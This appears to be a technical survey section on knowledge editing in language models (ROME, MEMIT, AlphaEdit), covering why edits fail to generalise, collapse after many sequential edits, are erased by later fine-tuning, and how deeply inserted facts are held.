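Ideally $s(k)$ would be 1 for every way of naming the edited subject and 0 for everything else. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, measured a normalised similarity of this kind in Llama 2 and found that real keys are far from this ideal.

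In a test of 100 CounterFact edits, rewording the subject's name or shuffling its tokens reduced the similarity to the original key from 1 to below 0.4, and sometimes to the level of a random key. Adding 512 tokens of unrelated text reduced it less, to between 0.2 and 0.9. An edit that makes the model place Slovenia in Antarctica can therefore fail when the prompt uses the name "Republic of Slovenia".

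Keys for different subjects can also be too similar. Yan and colleagues searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia for inputs whose keys were close to those of CounterFact subjects. The closest match for Michael Jordan was a passage ending in "Kobe", the first name of another basketball player, and for the BMW Z3 it was a passage ending in "The Toyota Celica". They report the similarity scores without dividing by the subject's similarity to itself, so the scores show that the keys overlap but not how much of an edit would carry over to the other input.

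Making the edit stronger so that it works on reworded names also increases its effect on unrelated subjects. If a reworded name has a similarity of 0.4, the edit must be 2.5 times as strong to have its full effect there. An unrelated subject with a similarity of 0.3 would then receive 0.75 of the original $u$ instead of 0.3.

Yan and colleagues instead trained a small adapter that moves the keys of reworded names closer to the edited key before they reach the down-projection. A gate leaves other keys unchanged. The table shows the percentage of edits in Llama 2 7B for which the new answer was the model's top prediction. The last column shows locality.

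| Method | Original prompt | Reworded subject | Shuffled subject | Long added text | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100.0 | 61.0 | 13.0 | 89.8 | 96.1 |
| ROME with adapter | 100.0 | 88.0 | 59.9 | 91.7 | 94.6 |
| MEMIT | 99.3 | 73.3 | 30.0 | 92.3 | 91.2 |
| MEMIT with adapter | 99.4 | 89.9 | 58.9 | 93.6 | 90.8 |

The adapter had seen these rewordings in training, though not the new answers. On rewordings it had not seen, ROME's success rose less, from 62.6 to 75.5 per cent. The edited matrix and block stayed the same, so the keys must cause many of the failures on rewordings. The choice of block also matters. In the location sweep by Yang and colleagues, edits carried over to rewordings best in early blocks.

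An edit can fail when the surrounding words change, even if the subject's name stays the same. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* tested facts that had been successfully inserted using questions, such as "Who was the architect of Villa Kampen?" When the prompt was reworded as an incomplete statement, such as "The architect of Villa Kampen is", the model failed to give the new answer about 70 per cent of the time. The different opening changes the key, but the written value may also contribute to the failure because the editor fitted it to the question format.

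### Edits that fire whenever the subject appears

An edit keyed to a subject writes its new value every time the subject's name appears. Attention at later tokens can then pick up that value even when it is irrelevant to the sentence. After one ROME edit that changed the Louvre's location to Rome, the model completed "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome".

The same edit does little when the prompt omits the subject's name. After an edit changed the French actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, GPT-2 answered "English" when the prompt named her, but still answered "French" when the prompt described her through one of her films. ROME fails on reversed relations for the same reason.

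How strongly the new answer intrudes depends partly on how probable the editing method makes it. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) found that an unedited Llama 3 8B gives facts it knows an average probability of 49 per cent. Facts inserted with EMMET, a batch version of ROME, averaged 99 per cent, and those inserted with AlphaEdit averaged 75 per cent.

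This excess arises because the gradient search for the new value continues after the new answer has become the most likely one. When Gupta and colleagues stopped the search at that point, the probabilities fell to 61 and 33 per cent. They did not test whether stopping early also keeps the new answer out of unrelated sentences, but it would be the natural first remedy to try, and it doesn't require editing a different matrix.

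Editing one fact can substantially change how the model processes that fact's subject, with little effect on other subjects. Friedman and Song edited single facts in Gemma-2-2B and scored, from 0 to 1, how well their learned MLP features accounted for the model's answer. The score dropped by about 0.3 on the edited prompts but hardly changed on prompts about neighbouring subjects.

Across 500 edits, 14.0 per cent of the features in use on the edited prompt became more active by an unusually large amount. Friedman and Song counted a change as unusually large if it exceeded 99 per cent of the changes on neighbouring prompts. Only 3.2 per cent of the features that the original model used became less active by that much. This again suggests that MEMIT mostly adds a new answer and removes little of the old one.

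### Related facts that stay the same

If the Space Needle were in Paris, its time zone, nearest airport and the language on its signs would also be different. Researchers call such consequences ripple effects, and weight edits often fail to produce them. MQuAKE, a 2023 benchmark by Zexuan Zhong and colleagues, tests edited models on questions that combine an edited fact with another one. For example, after an edit changes who the British prime minister is, the model must name the British prime minister's spouse. Editing methods that reliably inserted the new fact did very badly on such questions.

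Roi Cohen and colleagues found similar failures in 2023 with RippleEdits, a set of 5,000 edits and their consequences. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked best on their test. The models could therefore work out many of the consequences from a fact in the prompt, but writing the fact into the weights did not work as well.

This may be because of how models recall facts. To name the prime minister's spouse, the model first has to find the prime minister and then look up a fact about that person. But the edited answer usually reaches the end of the prompt only in later blocks, after the middle MLPs that look up facts about people have run. Also, if the model has stored a consequence separately, such as the Space Needle's time zone, that association has its own weights, which the edit doesn't change. ROME even discourages some of these changes by penalising values that alter how the model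 continues "The Space Needle is a".

In the 2025 tests of IntAttn-Edit on Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT's efficacy was above 90 per cent, but its portability, the score on related questions, was still only about 55. Editing attention as well raised portability by less than 2 points, so restricting edits to MLPs is probably not the main reason portability is low.

### Collapse after many edits

Leakage that is negligible after one edit can add up over hundreds. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* applied ROME to GPT-J up to 1,000 times in a row, each time with a new subject. Almost every new edit worked at first, but the model gradually lost facts from earlier edits and got worse at ordinary language tasks. Then, after 100 to 1,000 edits, a single edit erased nearly all the earlier ones, made the model fail the language tasks, and kept later edits from working reliably.

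These disabling edits moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal edits did. Fine-tuning the same part of the model, with a limit on the size of the change, erased earlier edits much faster than ROME did but caused no sudden breakdown. The sudden breakdown therefore came from ROME's method, not from editing that part of the model.

#### A fault in ROME's code

ROME's code caused much of the sudden collapse. It mixed two versions of the key, one averaged over texts with other words before the subject and one with no words before it. For some subjects, especially those at the start of a prompt, the two versions differ so much that the denominator in ROME's formula comes close to zero, which makes the weight change enormous. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) corrected the formula, and GPT-J then went through 5,000 successive edits without a sudden collapse. The weight changes grew smoothly and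 were orders of magnitude smaller than those made by disabling edits.

The corrected edits can still fail. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) used the averaged key throughout and retested the subjects that had caused collapse. The model no longer collapsed, but the edits often failed on the plain prompt because its key differed too much from the averaged one. With random text in front of the prompt, efficacy in GPT-2 XL rose to 100 per cent, but generalisation was only 16.9 per cent, compared with 41.9 per cent for other subjects.

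#### Growth of the edited matrix

Even without that fault, the edited matrix tends to grow with each edit. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* explains the growth with the simplest form of ROME's update, in which $C$ is the identity matrix. If $W_n$ is the matrix after $n$ edits, then

$$\|W_n\|^2 = \|W_{n-1}\|^2 + \frac{\|m_*\|^2 - \|W_{n-1}k_*\|^2}{\|k_*\|^2}.$$

The matrix's norm grows whenever the new value $m_*$ is longer than the output it replaces. With a key of length 1, an old output of length 1 and a new value of length 3, the squared norm rises by 8. A larger matrix produces larger outputs, and the gradient search tends to find still larger values for the next edit, so the norm grows roughly exponentially over successive edits.

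Such growth gives the edited blocks too much influence over the residual stream. Gupta and colleagues made 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100, changing the down-projections of blocks 4 to 8. MEMIT increased the norms of those matrices to more than 10 times their original values, while AlphaEdit roughly doubled them. Before editing, the MLP in block 8 supplied about 1 per cent of the total size of what attention and the MLPs added to the stream. After editing, it supplied 7 per cent with AlphaEdit and almost 40 per cent with MEMIT.

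The five edited MLPs together supplied 85 per cent after the MEMIT edits. Gupta and colleagues call this "importance hacking", because the edits succeed partly by outweighing what the rest of the network contributes. Other tasks need those contributions, so performance on them gets worse.

Two remedies were tested on MEMIT without changing which matrices it edits. One stops the search for each value early. The other adds a penalty $\lambda_n\|\widehat W - W_0\|^2$, which discourages the edited matrix $\widehat W$ from moving far from the original $W_0$. The table shows CounterFact scores in Llama 3 8B after all 10,000 edits.

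| Method | Efficacy (%) | Generalisation (%) | Locality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.7 | 49.3 | 51.3 |
| With early stopping | 65.8 | 57.6 | 50.3 |
| With norm penalty | 85.7 | 77.1 | 58.5 |
| With both | 88.8 | 78.2 | 60.1 |

MEMIT alone did no better than guessing. The norm penalty helped MEMIT much more than early stopping did, so the size of the accumulated change was a major cause of the failure. The penalty helped EMMET and AlphaEdit less, though early stopping improved both.

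*Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* offers an even narrower test, because it changes only the length of each new value. It rescales every value to the typical length in the original model. Once the matrix has grown so much that its existing outputs exceed this length, the next edit shrinks the matrix.

In Llama 3 8B, with one fact edited at a time, rescaling delayed MEMIT's collapse from about 400 edits to 1,500. AlphaEdit collapsed after about 4,000 edits without rescaling, but with it lasted through all 20,877 edits in the test. Rescaling did not make single edits noticeably less effective, so it doesn't work simply by weakening them.

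#### The same matrices with different updates

Inserting thousands of facts in one batch is much more stable than inserting them one by one, even in the same matrices. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* shows that this gap is avoidable. Suppose an editor calculates from the original model that a new fact needs an extra write of $r$ at key $k$. Because keys overlap, earlier edits may already write something at $k$. If the editor still adds all of $r$, it will overshoot, and such errors accumulate.

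The corrected update subtracts what earlier edits already contribute:

$$W_{n} = W_{n-1} + \big(r - (W_{n-1}-W_0)\,k\big)\,k^\top A_n^{-1},$$

where $A_n$ combines the old keys with those of every edit so far. For a single matrix, this gives the same result as editing all the facts together. The paper proves that the size of the total change then stays below a fixed limit. For updates that protect earlier keys but omit the correction, the limit grows with the logarithm of the number of edits, and for updates that ignore earlier edits it grows in proportion to that number.

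The three kinds of update ranked in the same order in experiments on Llama 3 8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-J. Updates that ignored earlier edits usually failed within a few hundred edits, those that protected earlier keys could fail after several thousand, and the corrected updates still worked after 10,000. In Qwen3-8B, the corrected form of MEMIT had 98.8 per cent efficacy after 1,000 CounterFact edits and 91.3 per cent after 10,000, while accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell only from 72.5 to 70.5 per cent. All three updates used the same kind of matrix, the same blocks and the same facts, so the update rule caused the difference.

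Editing whole passages causes collapse sooner, probably because each passage needs several writes. Liu and colleagues edited Qwen2.5-7B with 500 passages, one after another. Accuracy on three language tasks fell to almost zero within 100 edits with two older methods, AnyEdit and RECT, and by 500 edits with a newer one, MOSE. ManiEdit kept accuracy on all three tasks within about 2 points of the original.

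A model can avoid collapse and still give worse answers about neighbouring subjects. After all 20,877 CounterFact edits in Llama 3 8B, the rescaling method still had 98.0 per cent efficacy, but locality had fallen from 89.8 to 60.4 per cent. Limiting growth stops the edited blocks from overwhelming the model, but it doesn't separate overlapping keys.

This explanation applies to any matrix that an editor treats as a linear memory, because the equation for the norm holds for all of them. Repeated edits to an attention output projection could therefore cause the same feedback.

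### Later training can erase an edit

Developers often fine-tune a model after editing it. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, inserted facts into several models and then trained the models on unrelated commonsense questions. In Llama 2 7B, the success rate of 1,000 ZsRE edits made with AlphaEdit fell from 93.2 to 50.5 per cent after training with low-rank adapters, and to 24.4 per cent after full fine-tuning. In GPT-J, full fine-tuning hardly affected the same number of edits, so whether edits survive fine-tuning depends heavily on the model.

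How well an edit survives later training also depends on the editing method. After 100 edits to Llama 2, adapters lowered AlphaEdit's success rate by 35.4 points and MEMIT's by 9.7. Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit's edits are fragile because they lie in directions that hardly matter for the model's existing knowledge. Changes along those directions barely affect the model's other answers, so nothing keeps later training from making them.

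But fine-tuning can erase an edit without changing the edited matrix. Cheng and colleagues inserted 1,000 CounterFact facts into Llama 2 with AlphaEdit and then trained different parts of the model. The last column gives average accuracy on the commonsense tasks.

| Blocks trained after editing | Efficacy (%) | Generalisation (%) | Commonsense accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 95.8 | 4.8 |
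| All | 90.6 | 77.0 | 81.0 |
| Only the edited blocks | 57.8 | 61.0 | 65.4 |
| Only the other blocks | 60.3 | 54.4 | 72.5 |

Freezing the edited matrix is not enough to protect an edit. When training changed only the other blocks, about 40 per cent of the edits stopped working, even though the edited weights kept their values. Training can change the key that reaches the edited matrix from earlier blocks, or how later blocks use the matrix's output.

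The table also suggests that training all blocks erases the fewest edits. Cheng and colleagues think this is because the changes are spread more thinly across the network. The ranking is doubtful, because in their main results efficacy fell from 99.1 per cent to between 48.6 and 56.9 per cent after training, with the same model, editor and number of CounterFact edits. Different training settings might explain the discrepancy, but the ranking needs another test.

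When fine-tuning erases an edit, the model doesn't always return to its old answer. One edit changed the city where the engraver Laurent Cars worked from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered "London". Some edits began to work only after fine-tuning. When Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was edited to English, the model first answered "United States", then gave the intended "English" after fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues think fine-tuning had removed another edit that was suppressing "English".

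### How deeply a model holds an edited fact

A model can repeat an edited fact without using it the way it uses facts from its original training. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) call this difference "belief depth" in *Believe It or Not*. They test whether an inserted fact carries over to related contexts, whether the model keeps to it when challenged, and whether the fact's internal representation resembles that of genuine knowledge.

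By these standards, direct weight edits and simple prompting failed to implant facts deeply, but synthetic document fine-tuning often succeeded. In this method, a language model writes many documents consistent with the new fact, and the target model trains on them. The method worked less well for claims that contradict basic world knowledge. The model's belief in those claims was brittle, and its internal representation of them differed from that of genuine knowledge.

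The documents can present a fact in many wordings and alongside its consequences, so training on them affects many keys that an edit based on one prompt would miss. This may explain much of the advantage, but the two approaches differ in training data, method, and often the number of matrices they change, so comparing them can't show whether down-projections are a poor place for deep beliefs.

Evidence from another task suggests they need not be. In the risk experiment by Wang, Engels and colleagues, training one down-projection was enough for Gemma 3 12B to describe its own attitude to risk. A direct test would compare a down-projection with an attention output projection in the same block, each trained alone on the synthetic documents with the same number of parameters.
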